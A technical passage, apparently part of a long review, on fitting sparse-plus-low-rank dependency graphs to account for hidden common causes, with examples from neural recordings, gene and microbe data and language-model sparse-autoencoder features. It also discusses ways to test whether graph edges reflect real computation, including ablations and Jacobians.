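| Graphical lasso | 18% |
| Sparse minus low-rank | 29% |
| Thresholded graphical lasso | 32% |

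If the neurons' preferences were evenly spread over the eight directions, random edges would score about 12.5%. Both methods designed to handle hidden variables therefore did much better than the plain graphical lasso. The gap between 29% and 32% means little because the graphs had different numbers of edges. If the strongest edges tend to join similar neurons, deleting weak edges raises any graph's score. Comparing graphs with equal numbers of edges would be fairer.

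A graph can also score well because the method failed to remove a common cause. The moving stripes are one such cause, since neurons that prefer the same direction respond together when the stripes move that way. Yatsenko and colleagues first subtracted the average response to each direction. Without that step, a method that fails to adjust for the stimulus will produce a graph with many edges between neurons with the same preference.

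In Wang and Allen's simulations, thresholding recovered edges better than the sparse-minus-low-rank method in nearly every setting. The basic simulation had 30 recorded variables and 20 hidden ones, each connected to all 30. These connections all had the same strength, so $L$ had rank one and equal entries, which is the kind of hidden effect the sparse-minus-low-rank method assumes. Equal entries also suit thresholding, because they shift the entry for every pair by the same amount, and a single cutoff can then remove all the false edges if the true ones are stronger. The result is weaker evidence about recordings like the earlier one, where the estimated $L$ had rank 72.

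Vinci, Ventura and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusted regularization of cortical covariance*, question the assumption that $S$ is sparse. They studied spike counts, the number of times each neuron fires in a fixed period, from electrodes in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They describe partial correlations in such data as "neither large nor sparse". Their method uses a weaker penalty for pairs of neurons that are close together or have similar tuning, and estimates from the data how much distance and tuning should affect the penalty.

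In their simulations with 50 recorded and 20 hidden neurons, the sparse-minus-low-rank method estimated the partial correlations more accurately than the graphical lasso but was no better at finding edges. Their distance-based method did better on both counts, even though it did not model hidden variables. Adding a low-rank part did not improve it further. The simulation favoured their method, because they had made the strength of the true dependencies fall with distance. Half of all pairs had an edge, so $S$ was far from sparse. Even so, the result shows that the low-rank part can improve the estimated matrix without improving the graph, which is what matters for mapping features.

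In their analysis of 100 real neurons, the edge list depended heavily on the analyst's choices. For vertical stripes, they found 1,160 edges when they allowed an estimated 10% of them to be false, and 350 when they allowed 5%. Another variant of the graphical lasso found 681 edges, only about half of which were among the 1,160.

The share of negative edges also fell from 26% in the larger graph to 12% in the smaller one. Yatsenko and colleagues likewise found, across their sites, that graphs with more edges had a higher share of negative ones. Negative edges seem among the least certain in both studies, so they deserve extra checks before anyone interprets them as inhibition.

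### Checking edges against known wiring

Few researchers have been able to compare inferred connections with real ones. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* describes a study by Gerhard and colleagues that compared several methods on a small circuit with known anatomy. A generalised linear model, which can predict each neuron's spikes from the recent spikes of the others, succeeded in inferring the connections, while linear models failed. Evidence from one small circuit isn't conclusive, but the precision matrix is also a linear method, and with 150-millisecond bins it ignores most of the timing between spikes.

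Timing may also help separate direct links from shared influences. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) derives formulas for inferring connections from the fastest part of the correlations between neurons. Its authors speculate that the approach should work when the population's collective, low-rank activity is slow enough. They leave the problem of unrecorded neurons to a later paper. A similar approach may work in language models, since a text's topic changes slowly while many features switch on and off from one token to the next.

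A much larger check is now possible in the same part of the mouse brain that Yatsenko and colleagues studied. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* presents the MICrONS data set, which combines calcium imaging with a map of the synapses in about a cubic millimetre of tissue. One could fit the sparse-minus-low-rank model to the activity and count how many of its edges match a synapse. The recordings cover only excitatory neurons, so they would test the positive edges much better than the negative ones. The inhibitory neurons would be hidden variables, and the method suits them because many of them probably affect a large number of recorded cells.

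*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with highly correlated responses to natural videos tend to connect to one another, both within and between visual areas. This finding from the synapse map agrees with the tuning pattern in the earlier graphs and makes their positive edges more plausible. But a general tendency doesn't show that any particular edge is a synapse, and a list of similarly tuned pairs would reproduce the same tendency.

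Even a good match with the synapse map would not show that activity in one cell changes activity in another. Kass, Bong and colleagues write in their 2023 review, *Identification of interacting neural populations*, that partial correlations rarely justify causal claims, even with timing information. Causation is easier to test in artificial networks, because a researcher can change one feature and measure what happens to another.

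### Genes and microbes

Applications to genes and microbes rely on similarly indirect checks. The concave-penalty version by Wang and colleagues recovered edges well in simulations with 45 recorded and five hidden variables. They then applied it to 1,146 genes in four types of childhood brain tumour, one of which had only eight samples, and judged the graphs by whether they contained biological pathways already associated with each type. Finding genes already linked to a tumour type in such a graph is weak evidence that its individual edges are correct.

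Bioconductor's tutorial *Learning latent variable graphical models* tests whether the graph is reproducible in data on gut bacteria. It reports that removing the low-rank part made the networks from two rounds of the American Gut project more consistent with each other. This comparison is useful if the hidden influences differed between rounds, as laboratory processing might have, but it can't detect an error that affects both rounds equally.

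GGLasso's *Soil microbiome networks* suggests a more direct check on $L$. It fits the model to 116 groups of bacteria in 88 soil samples and aims to show that the hidden variables correspond to environmental conditions, such as acidity, that are not in the graph. The same check would work well in a language model, where token position is known exactly. A researcher could leave position out and test whether $L$ recovers it, then whether the edges in $S$ match those from a fit that adjusts for position directly.

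## What dependency graphs of language-model features have shown

No one has published a fit of the sparse-minus-low-rank model to an artificial network. The closest evidence comes from separate sparse regressions of each SAE feature on others. Most other maps of features use correlations or co-activation counts, which don't adjust for other features.

### Correlation and co-activation graphs

Naik, Jain and Muis (2019) fitted a dependency graph to a neural network in *Network Learning for Neural Model Interpretability*, a class project at Carnegie Mellon University. They trained a small network with 32 hidden neurons to classify the sentiment of sentences. They then ran the nodewise lasso on those neurons and divided the resulting graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with many edges between them. One community responded mostly to positive words and another mostly to negative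 ones.

A sentence's sentiment probably drives many of the 32 neurons at once, so these communities may largely reflect a shared cause that $L$ is meant to absorb. The penalty does little to prevent this. Naik and colleagues took its formula from Meinshausen and Bühlmann and describe the penalty as limiting the probability of false edges to 5%. But the original guarantee covers only edges that join parts of the graph with no true path between them, and no such parts exist if one hidden cause makes all the neurons dependent.

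*Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) applied the lasso to the outputs of image classifiers, predicting the score for one category from the scores for the others. The paper computed covariances without subtracting the means, which adds $\mu\mu^{\top}$ to the covariance matrix, where $\mu$ is the vector of mean scores. This subtracts a rank-one matrix from the precision matrix, as a hidden variable would.

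By 2024, researchers were building much larger graphs from SAE features. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) correlated features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. Even with that many tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and they warn that correlations based on so few joint firings may be spurious. Many of the strong correlations were between near-copies of the same feature. For example, features for panic in layers 0 to 5 each correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with a feature in the next layer. Pooling these layers would make the covariance matrix nearly singular, and a single correlation of 0.99 would raise a diagonal entry of $K$ from 1 to at least 50.

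Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of features within a single layer that represent different meanings of a word. When the meaning is ambiguous, several features in a cluster fire, and the word is a narrow common cause of them. Li and colleagues tested whether features that co-occur also have similar decoder directions. The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did after random relabelling. This rules out coincidence, but document type could still explain the agreement if, for example, the decoder directions of code features share a component that marks text as code.

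More recent work uses co-activation graphs mainly to group features. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) computes the mutual information between the firing patterns of each pair of features, keeps the top 1% of pairs, and finds 814 communities of at least four features. Keeping a fixed share of pairs may be fine for grouping features, but it gives the same number of edges whether the dependencies are strong or weak, so the graph's density is uninformative.

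Deng et al. (2026) test such groups directly by ablating and amplifying co-activating features. A few graphs with similar names have a different purpose. For example, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) draws a separate graph for each feature, with edges between tokens rather than features.

### Regressing each feature on its neighbours

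The forum report *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* gives the most detailed account of a nodewise-lasso graph for SAE features. The goal was to map redundancy among features, including feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates splitting with a "math" feature that becomes separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger SAE.

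The largest test used an SAE with about 131,000 features on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. It belongs to a public collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*. The analysis had five steps:

1. Record the features' activations on random passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text.
2. Correlate each feature with the others, convert the correlations to approximately normal scores with Fisher's transformation, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives. Keep the strongest few features as candidate neighbours.
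3. Tune the lasso penalty for each feature and regress the feature on its candidates.
4. Draw an edge only if each feature's regression selects the other.
5. Repeat all this on 30 random samples. Each time, run the same analysis on a copy of the data with every feature's values shuffled separately.

The shuffled copies show how many edges would appear if all the features were independent. Dividing that number by the number of edges in the real data gives the estimated false discovery rate.

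| Resamples containing the edge | Edges in the real data | Edges expected from shuffling | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The final graph contains the 57,047 edges that appeared at least twice. These counts imply that a single resample produced about 12,000 to 16,000 edges on average, and a single shuffle about 6,600. Roughly half the edges in any one graph were therefore no better than chance, which made the repetition essential.

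Of the chance edges, 1,981 appeared in more than one shuffle. Only about two would have done so if chance edges had fallen evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs, so they must be concentrated on certain pairs, perhaps those whose features fire often. This concentration can make the bound for stability selection too optimistic.

The author inspected only the 302 edges found in every resample. They involve 227 features, 98 of which form one large connected component. The smaller components are easier to interpret:

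- Nine features for possessive pronouns and some of their context.
- Nine for forms of "to be" followed by descriptions.
- Seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb.
- Five for "has been".
- Five for negations such as "not" and "didn't".

Many tiny components seemed to consist of duplicated features with similar decoder directions. Within the large component, some communities had a recognisable theme, such as proper names, but others mixed technical jargon, legal language, code and formatting. Across the stable edges, edge strength was only weakly related to the similarity between the two features' decoder directions.

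The author calls the work a proof of concept and lists several caveats. SAE activations aren't Gaussian, so the result is not a true precision graph. The screening step makes every edge depend on raw correlations. Stability across samples of one data set does not show that the features represent the network faithfully. Requiring an edge to appear in all 30 resamples is so strict that most of the remaining edges reflect common grammar. Some of the method's settings need more thorough tuning, and each resample had only one shuffled copy.

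### What screening and small samples leave out

Each regression used 200 activation samples per feature. An average feature in this SAE fires on about 0.1% of tokens, so 200 random tokens would include an average of 0.2 on which it fires. The samples therefore probably over-represent tokens on which the feature fires. If so, each regression describes a different selection of text, chosen according to the feature it predicts. The results may then differ from those for ordinary text, for the same reason that analysing only refusals can distort a graph.

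Fisher's transformation is also unreliable here. If two features each fire on only one token in a sample, and it happens to be the same token, their correlation is exactly 1.

Screening can miss some of the redundancy the author hoped to find. Suppose a general feature fires on 1% of tokens and a specific one on 0.1%. If they are nested, so that the general feature also fires whenever the specific one does, their on-off indicators have a correlation of about 0.31, which screening might detect. In complete absorption, the general feature stays off whenever the specific one fires, and their correlation is −0.003, which is impossible to detect with 200 samples. A graph built from the strongest correlations is therefore much better at finding nested features than at finding absorption.

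Screening can also strengthen false edges. In the legal-text example, regressing each feature on all 999 others leaves each pair with a partial correlation of 0.001. If screening keeps 20 candidates, each regression adjusts for only those 20, and the partial correlation between the feature and a candidate rises to about 0.05. The features screened out act as hidden variables in that regression, even though the SAE computed them.

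The small number of edges is poor evidence that hidden influences are weak. Wang and Allen attributed the graphical lasso's dense graph of mouse neurons to the many unrecorded cells, but here the method itself limits the number of edges. It keeps only a few candidates per feature, uses small samples and requires both regressions to agree.

### Comparing graphs from two collections of text

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) reports a similar method. The method screens features by their support (which probably means the inputs on which they fire), runs the nodewise lasso and sets a null level for the edges by resampling. The paper applies it to Gemma Scope features on two text collections, FineWeb and WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge.

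The graphs are sparse, stable under resampling and modular, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. Some of their structure appears in both collections and some in only one. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor the raw activation correlations explain the graphs well.

The organisation shared by the two collections is the more persuasive result. FineWeb covers many subjects, so the difference between biology and other subjects could create edges in its graph. That difference is mostly absent within WMDP-bio, so edges found in both collections are unlikely to depend on it. Those edges could still come from causes that act in any text, such as position, word length and grammar.

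The mismatch with raw correlations is harder to interpret, because a regression on other features generally gives a different graph from raw correlations whether or not there are hidden variables.

### Why the shuffled data cannot reveal a hidden cause

Neither the forum report's pipeline nor the three components listed in the ICML abstract include a term for hidden variables. The forum report relies on its null test to identify false edges, but that test addresses a different problem.

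Shuffling each feature separately removes all dependence between features, including dependence from hidden causes, so an edge between two features that share a hidden cause easily passes the shuffle test. The 3.5% is therefore an estimate of the share of edges due to chance, and the share due to hidden causes could be far larger.

Requiring an edge to recur helps with very broad causes. In the legal-text example, each feature has 999 equally good neighbours, and a lasso on a small sample will tend to select a different few each time. Suppose it selects five neighbours for each feature in each resample. If the two regressions always select the same pairs, each pair has a 0.5% chance of getting an edge in each resample. About 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs would then get an edge at least twice in 30 resamples, and almost certainly none would get one in all 30. If the regressions select pairs independently,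 hardly any pair would get an edge even twice. One broad cause could therefore account for thousands of the 57,047 edges or almost none, depending on how often the regressions select the same pairs.

If a hidden cause drives only three features, each has just two good candidates for an edge, so the same three edges will appear in nearly every resample. The 302 most stable edges are therefore the least likely to come from an influence spread evenly over many features, but recurrence doesn't distinguish direct links from narrow shared causes.

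If a sample includes several tokens from the same document, shuffling tokens individually also destroys the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Chance correlations are then smaller in the shuffled data than in the real data, so the estimated false discovery rate is too low. Shuffling whole documents would fix this but would still remove the correlations that shared topics cause between features. A simulation with hidden variables and no edges, as described earlier, is the better test.

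### What a low-rank part would change

The sampling would have to change first, because the low-rank part $L$ describes all the features together. They need one covariance matrix computed from a common set of tokens, instead of a separate sample for each feature, and that set would have to contain far more than 200 tokens.

Of the published observations, the 98-feature component in the forum report seems the best candidate for a hidden influence. Sparse regressions that cannot represent a broad cause connect the affected features through a limited number of edges, which can produce a large, loosely connected group whose members have little in common. The component fits this pattern, with at most 302 edges among its 4,753 pairs and communities that mix legal language, code and names. But its edges appear in all 30 resamples, so a hidden influence would have to be uneven enough that the same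 pairs came out strongest every time. Chains of real dependencies could also join unrelated groups into one component. Fitting a model with the low-rank term $L$ would help distinguish these explanations, because the component should break up if a hidden influence produced it.

Hidden common causes may also explain the differences between the two ICML graphs. FineWeb and WMDP-bio contain different mixtures of topics, and a topic that varies in only one collection can create edges only there. If so, the sparse parts $S$ from the two collections should be more alike than the current graphs are, much as removing the low-rank part made the gut-bacteria networks more consistent. The comparison should include only features that fire often enough in both collections, because otherwise some edges will be missing from one graph only because their features rarely fire there.

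The small grammatical components would probably remain in a fit with $L$. For 13,000 features, a reasonable starting ratio of the penalties is $\gamma\approx0.027$. At that ratio, GGLasso would replace a fully connected group of features with a hidden variable only if the group had at least 39 members, assuming equal negative entries in $S$. The groups for pronouns and forms of "to be" have nine members each, so their edges would remain whether the features depend on one another directly or all respond to the same small set of words.

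Duplicated features would stay linked too, because their shared cause affects only two features, so it appears as an edge whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. It is better to merge duplicates before fitting. Near-copies can also make real edges look unstable, because the lasso may select the edge to one copy in one resample and the edge to the other in the next.

Ma and colleagues argue that the low-rank part can also absorb dense, spurious correlations that come from small samples or from a model that doesn't fit the data, which keeps them out of $S$. This matters for SAE features because they violate the Gaussian model badly. But it would also make $L$ harder to interpret, since part of it would reflect the features' sparse activations rather than any hidden influence.

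### A co-occurrence graph beside a mechanism graph

Two graphs of the same model can be quite different. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) ran a biology textbook through Gemma 2 and built one graph from co-occurrence and another from the network's weights and activity.

They first selected features that were characteristic of biology, using textbooks on world history and geology for contrast. In the co-occurrence graph, two features $a$ and $b$ have a weight equal to the number of sentences containing both, divided by the number containing at least one:

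$$J_{ab}=\frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa}+C_{bb}-C_{ab}}.$$

Here $C_{ab}$ counts the sentences in which both features are present, and $C_{aa}$ counts those with feature $a$. Each feature keeps its strongest neighbours.

The graph recovered the book's organisation well. At the sentence level, 87% of the total edge weight joined features with the same main chapter. Random edges would give about 5% in a book of about 20 chapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of features contributed to this result, because it favoured features concentrated in particular chapters.

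A graph that agrees with a textbook's chapters succeeds as a map of the book, but its edges may not be direct dependencies, because the chapter's subject is an obvious common cause. Chapter is a recorded variable, so $L$ doesn't have to account for it. A researcher could subtract each feature's average within each chapter, as Yatsenko and colleagues did for each stimulus direction, and then see which edges remain.

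Adjusting for chapters would not remove narrower common causes. For example, a feature labelled "yellow" has an edge to a feature for national parks. They fire together mostly in sentences about Yellowstone, so the edge comes from a place name and has little to do with colour.

The second graph, which they call a mechanism graph, links features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the change that the network makes between two points instead of rebuilding its input. Each transcoder unit reads one direction in layer 20 and writes another in layer 21. For a chosen sentence, the weight of the edge from source feature $a$ to target feature $b$ is

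$$F_{ab}=\sum_{i}\sum_{k} g_{ia}\,A_{ak}\,t_{ik}\,G_{bk}\,g'_{ib}.$$

The sums run over the tokens $i$ and the transcoder units $k$. $g_{ia}$ is 1 when the source feature is active on token $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $g'_{ib}$ is defined the same way for the target feature. $t_{ik}$ is the activity of unit $k$ on token $i$. $A_{ak}$ measures how well the source feature's decoder direction matches the unit's input direction, and $G_{bk}$ measures how well the unit's output direction matches the target feature's encoder direction. Negative matches count as zero.

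A shared topic alone cannot create an edge in this graph, because some transcoder unit must also connect the two features through its weights. An edge is therefore better evidence of computation than co-occurrence is. But its weight is high whenever that pathway exists and both features are active, even if the target feature is active mainly because the residual stream carried it forward from an earlier layer. The graph also omits every case where one feature suppresses another, because negative matches are set to zero. Winnicki and colleagues say that an edge is not a claim about unique causal structure in the model.

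Individual edges in one graph cannot be used to confirm edges in the other, because one graph connects features within a layer and the other connects features across layers. The evaluation tests whether the graphs match the book's structure and are easy to read, so it does not establish how the two graphs are related.

The sparse part $S$ would fit between them. An edge in $S$ between two layer-21 features should indicate a source that few other features share, such as a transcoder unit that writes to both. If $S$ successfully removes broad influences, its edges should coincide with shared transcoder units more often than the strongest co-occurrence edges do.

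### How close anyone has come to a full fit

Some recent projects fit more elaborate graphs than the nodewise lasso produces. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned directed acyclic graphs over SAE features from GPT-2 Medium on three reasoning benchmarks. The graphs contain 5–6% of possible edges and are stable across random seeds.

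The approach follows DAGMA, a structure-learning method. In its standard form, DAGMA assumes that each variable has independent noise, which rules out hidden common causes. Stability across seeds doesn't test this assumption, because a hidden common cause would produce the same edges with every seed. The direction of the edges also calls for caution, because features from the same layer and token cannot affect one another.

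*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) learns the graph and the SAE dictionary together, so each shapes the other. This may produce more useful features, but the graph is then partly a product of training, not an independent description of a finished dictionary.

Limits on computing power do not explain the lack of a full fit. The Gemma 2 27B SAE has about 134 active features per token, so at most 13,400 of its features can fire on 1% of tokens or more. Each matrix for that many features takes about 1.4 GB, and by the earlier estimate a GPU could complete one fit in about four minutes. Those features make up no more than a tenth of the dictionary, but they probably include many of the grammatical features in the most stable edges, so one could compare the resulting graph directly with the published one.

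## Testing whether an edge reflects computation in the network

An edge in $S$ describes how two features vary together over a body of text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such evidence on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, which runs from observation to intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. Without further assumptions, only an intervention can distinguish causation from a common cause. Accounting for hidden variables with $L$ rules out some alternative explanations for an edge, but the evidence is still observational. In an artificial network, researchers can intervene by changing any feature and rerunning the network.

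### Edges within one layer

Within a layer, the sparse plus low-rank split can only separate sources that reach a few features from those that reach many. It cannot separate causation from confounding there, because features from the same layer and token do not affect each other.

Even so, an edge doesn't guarantee that two features share a source. Suppose features 1 and 2 share one upstream source, features 2 and 3 share another, and each feature is the sum of its sources plus noise. If all the sources and noise terms are independent with variance 1, features 1 and 3 are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given feature 2 is −0.2. Both sources affect feature 2, so conditioning on it correlates the sources, and therefore features 1 and 3. The two pairs that do share a source have partial correlations of about 0.45.

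Inverting $S$ helps find these false edges, because $S^{-1}$ is the covariance that remains after removing the hidden variables' effects. In this example, the entry for features 1 and 3 is zero in $S^{-1}$ but not in $S$. An edge with a negative partial correlation and almost no covariance in $S^{-1}$ therefore probably doesn't come from a shared source.

### Edges across layers

When the recorded features come from several layers, an edge can reflect a real connection, where the network uses the earlier feature to compute the later one. An edge can also join two earlier features that the network uses to compute the same later one.

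Suppose two early features, one for legal vocabulary and one for questions, are independent and each have variance 1. A later feature for requests for legal advice equals $w$ times each of them plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The partial correlation is $w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$ between each early feature and the later one, and $-w^2/(w^2+\sigma^2)$ between the two early features, which have no real connection. With $w=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, these are 0.71 and −0.5, as in the earlier three-variable example. If the noise variance falls to 0.1, they become 0.95 and −0.91. The false edge gets stronger as the recorded features explain more of the later one, so it can be strong in networks, which contain little noise.

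Refitting without the later layer removes this edge, because the analysis no longer conditions on the common effect. Ablating the legal feature, which means setting it to zero, changes the later feature but not the question feature, so the edge does not reflect an effect of the legal feature on the question feature.

### Directed methods that start from the sparse part

Statisticians have tried to recover the direction of effects from $S$ without intervening. In *Robust causal structure learning with some hidden variables*, Frot, Nandy and Maathuis (2017) first fit the sparse-minus-low-rank model, then pass $S^{-1}$ to greedy equivalence search, an algorithm that assumes there are no hidden variables. The search adds arrows one at a time to improve a penalised likelihood, then deletes arrows one at a time to improve it further.

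The result is usually a set of directed graphs, because several graphs can imply the same conditional independences. For example, A→B→C and A←B→C both make A and C independent given B, so we cannot tell them apart from observational data without further assumptions. A common effect can be identified because it implies different independences. In the legal-advice example, the two early features are uncorrelated in $S^{-1}$ but dependent given the later one, so we can point both arrows at the later feature and remove the false edge between the early ones.

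The theory needs several assumptions:

- The recorded features follow a linear model without feedback loops, and no effects cancel exactly.
- There are few hidden variables, each with widespread effects, and changing a recorded feature does not change them.
- There are at least twice as many samples as features.

The data don't have to be Gaussian, and a version based on Kendall's $\tau$ tolerates outliers. Effects that pass from one recorded feature to another through a hidden one count as direct.

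In simulations with 50 recorded variables, Frot and colleagues added five or ten hidden variables, each affecting 70% of the recorded ones. Their method was better at finding the undirected edges than methods that ignored hidden variables or regressed out leading components, even when the component-based methods used the best possible number of components. It was also the only method that improved as the sample grew, though no method worked well with 50 samples.

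They also studied 501 genes in 247 ovarian tumours, far fewer samples than their theory requires. Every method did about equally well when checked against a database of all known gene interactions. Their method did clearly better than the others on interactions between transcription factors, which are regulatory proteins, and their target genes. These interactions are the most likely to be causal. This is better evidence than most applications of $S-L$ have, because the reference edges came from outside the data.

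Yu and Honorio try to recover a single directed graph. Their algorithm finds the feature with the smallest diagonal entry in $S$ and treats it as one that affects no other recorded feature. It divides the other entries in that feature's row of $S$ by minus the diagonal entry to get the weights of the arrows into the feature. It then deletes the feature, refits the model and repeats.

For this to work, a feature that affects nothing must always have a smaller diagonal entry than one that affects something. Equal noise variances guarantee this condition, but networks can easily violate it. In the legal-advice example with $w=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the later feature has a diagonal entry of 10 and each early feature has one of 3.5, so the algorithm would remove an early feature first and get the direction wrong.

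Yu and Honorio's simulations use much easier conditions. The noise levels are similar, direct effects have weights of ±1, and hidden effects have weights of ±1/4. With 30 recorded variables and two hidden ones, the algorithm recovered the graph well from about 1,700 samples.

Ma and colleagues use the split only to list candidate links for a later search. They include every pair with $|S_{ij}|+|L_{ij}|$ above one millionth, because the ordinary split tends to put true edges in $L$ instead of $S$. On simulated graphs of 100–200 variables with no hidden variables, their list contained 98% of the true edges, compared with 81% for the graphical lasso. The final graph's F1 score rose by only 3.3% on average, but the running time fell by 53%.

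The F1 score rose from 0.31 to 0.43 on measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in 7,466 cells, for which biologists have agreed on a reference graph. The ordinary split reached 0.38, with higher precision but lower recall.

This screen seems unsuited to hidden variables that affect many features, because they make nearly every entry of $L$ nonzero. In the legal-text example with 1,000 features, the screen would keep all 499,500 pairs. Ma and colleagues' simulations with hidden variables had only 15–25 recorded variables.

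Most of this machinery is unnecessary for a network, because the architecture already restricts arrows to run from earlier layers to later ones. A researcher can therefore use $S^{-1}$ to regress each later feature on earlier-layer features only. These regressions never condition on a common effect in a later layer, so they cannot create the false edge between the legal and question features. They still depend on a correct sparse plus low-rank split and on having recorded the intermediate features.

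### Ablating and amplifying features

To test an edge between layers, one can set the earlier feature to zero on tokens where it fires and measure the change in the later feature. Controls should include zeroing other features with similar firing rates and strengths, since removing almost anything from an activation has some effect. The SAE's reconstruction error should stay in the activation, because otherwise the measured change includes the effect of removing it.

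An ablation measures the total effect along all routes, while an edge in $S$ is a dependence that remains after conditioning on the features in between. Holding those intermediate features at their original values during the ablation isolates the more direct effect. A null result is not conclusive, because another pathway may compensate for the ablated feature.

Edges within a layer need a different test, which is to ablate upstream features one at a time and record which features in the layer change. If an edge reflects a narrow shared source, ablating some upstream feature should change the two features the edge connects and few others. Ablating a source captured by the low-rank part $L$ should change many features, roughly in proportion to one linear combination of the columns of $L$. These ablations would test the interpretation of both the sparse part and $L$.

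The largest published test of co-activation groups measured how ablating them affects model output. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts about countries, translations and verbs. For each prompt, they linked features in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They discarded features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text and ablated each connected group that remained.

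Typically only two or three groups per prompt affected the output much more than the others. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a group matters for the answer, at least when computed from a few dozen tokens.

The influential groups affected the model's answers. Deng and colleagues ablated the groups for the prompt's country or question and amplified groups from other prompts. In one case, the model gave Nigeria's language when asked for China's. The table shows how often the model gave the answer each edit was meant to produce.

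| Task | Change the subject | Change the question | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Using only the most influential feature for each subject or question lowered the three country figures to 83%, 83% and 75%. Groups therefore contain information that individual features lack, though one feature accounts for most of the effect.

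The ablations also differed in how specific their effects were. Ablating the country groups left accuracy on the verb task at 100%, while ablating the verb groups cut accuracy on country facts to 73%. Deng and colleagues also chose and combined the groups by hand, using different rules for different tasks.

These experiments show that some groups control the answer, but they don't test the edges inside the groups. A group could steer the model perfectly even if none of its features affected each other. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about circuits, which are subnetworks thought to perform a particular task. Ablating a circuit shows an effect on the prompts tested, but it doesn't rule out other circuits with the same effect.

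### Computing connections with the Jacobian

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of later features with respect to earlier ones. It shows how much each later feature would change after a tiny change in each earlier one, and it can be computed without a statistical model.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compute the Jacobian across a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the block's input and another on its output. The function from input features to output features decodes the input features with the first SAE, runs the block, and encodes the result with the second.

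A full Jacobian for 32,000 input and 32,000 output features has about a billion entries per token. But each SAE allows only 32 active features, so at most 1,024 entries matter on any token. For the simple feed-forward blocks in GPT-2-style models, three matrix multiplications and a few operations that take little compute give all of these entries.

Farnik and colleagues also add a penalty on the size of the Jacobian's entries to the training loss, which pushes the SAEs towards features with few connections. Training a pair of SAEs this way took 72 minutes on one small model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. With a moderate penalty, the Jacobian became far sparser and the SAEs remained about as accurate and interpretable as ordinary ones.

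Derivatives only describe small changes, so the researchers also tried larger ones. They subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation (the median activation was 2.5). In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. The function is therefore mostly linear, which is encouraging for a linear method such as $S-L$.

Farnik and colleagues tested whether the penalty alone could produce a sparse Jacobian by repeating the training on a network with random weights. The resulting Jacobian was much denser, so the sparsity depends partly on structure that the language model learned.

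Ordinary SAEs had many more large Jacobian entries than SAEs trained with the Jacobian penalty, so an $S$ that spans a feed-forward block may not be sparse for ordinary SAEs. Features trained with the penalty should suit the sparsity assumption better.

A researcher could also use the Jacobian to predict $S$, because the earlier formula for $S$ in a linear causal model needs only the direct effects $B$ and the noise variances $N$. They could use average Jacobian entries for $B$, estimate $N$ from the regression residuals, and compare the predicted edges with the fitted ones. The comparison may show that an edge between two early features with no Jacobian entry of its own comes from a common effect. It is incomplete because Farnik and colleagues' method covers one feed-forward block at a time, while information also travels through attention and the residual stream.

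### Recording a suspected hidden variable

One can test whether topic or position contributes to $L$ by recording it and refitting the model with it included, much as Taeb and Chandrasekaran did with candidate economic variables. If the added variable is exactly one of the hidden ones, the rank of $L$ should fall by one and the edges among the original features should stay the same.

Adding a noisy measurement of a hidden variable won't lower the rank of $L$. In the four-feature example, adding a measurement that has a correlation of 0.90 with the hidden variable reduces the entries of $L$ for the original features from 0.16 to 0.08, but the rank is still one. Even a good topic classifier may therefore leave half of topic's contribution in $L$. Comparing the eigenvalues of $L$ for the original features before and after adding the measurement is more informative than comparing the ranks.

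Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, give a practical reason to look for hidden common causes. They studied which feed-forward blocks contribute to toxic output in Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. Some topics attract more toxic language than others, so a block that only responds to politics could appear to contribute to toxic output.

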